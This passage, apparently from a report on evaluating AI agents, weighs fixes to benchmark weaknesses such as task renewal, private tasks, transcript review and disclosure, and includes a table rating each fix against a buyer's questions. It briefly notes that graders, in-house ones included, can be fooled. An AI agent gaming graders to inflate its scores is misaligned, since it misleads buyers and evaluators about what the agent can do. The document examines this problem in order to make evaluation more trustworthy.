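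Renewal also makes scores harder to compare over time. A model that scores 45% on version 2.0 may be better than one that scored 50% on version 1.1, so evaluators have to pay to rerun older models on the new version. New tasks can also introduce faults, so each version needs its own audit.

Private tasks and public audit trails also conflict, since a published transcript can reveal a task and its answer. Evaluators could let independent reviewers read the tasks and transcripts in confidence. Evaluators who regularly replace their tasks could also publish each retired set. Outsiders could then find its faults, though only after buyers had relied on the scores.

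### Which part of the buyer's reasoning each repair supports

Most of the repairs help to show only that an agent did the tasks and has the ability they were meant to measure. Private tasks from real companies also help to show whether it can do a buyer's own tasks, and disclosure lets a buyer see whether the test used a scaffold similar to theirs. No repair to a public benchmark does much to show that an agent will behave well in daily use, because the benchmark can't cover the agent's work inside a particular company. In-house testing and supervision can help to show this, but a company's own graders can be as easy to fool as public ones.

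The ratings in the table are judgments based on this evidence.

| Repair | The agent did the tasks | It has the ability | It can do our tasks | It will behave well in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Patches | Partly | No | No | No |
| Replacing faulty tasks | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Reading transcripts | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Disclosure | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
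| Private tasks | No | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Renewed tasks | No | Partly | No | No |
| In-house tests and supervision | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
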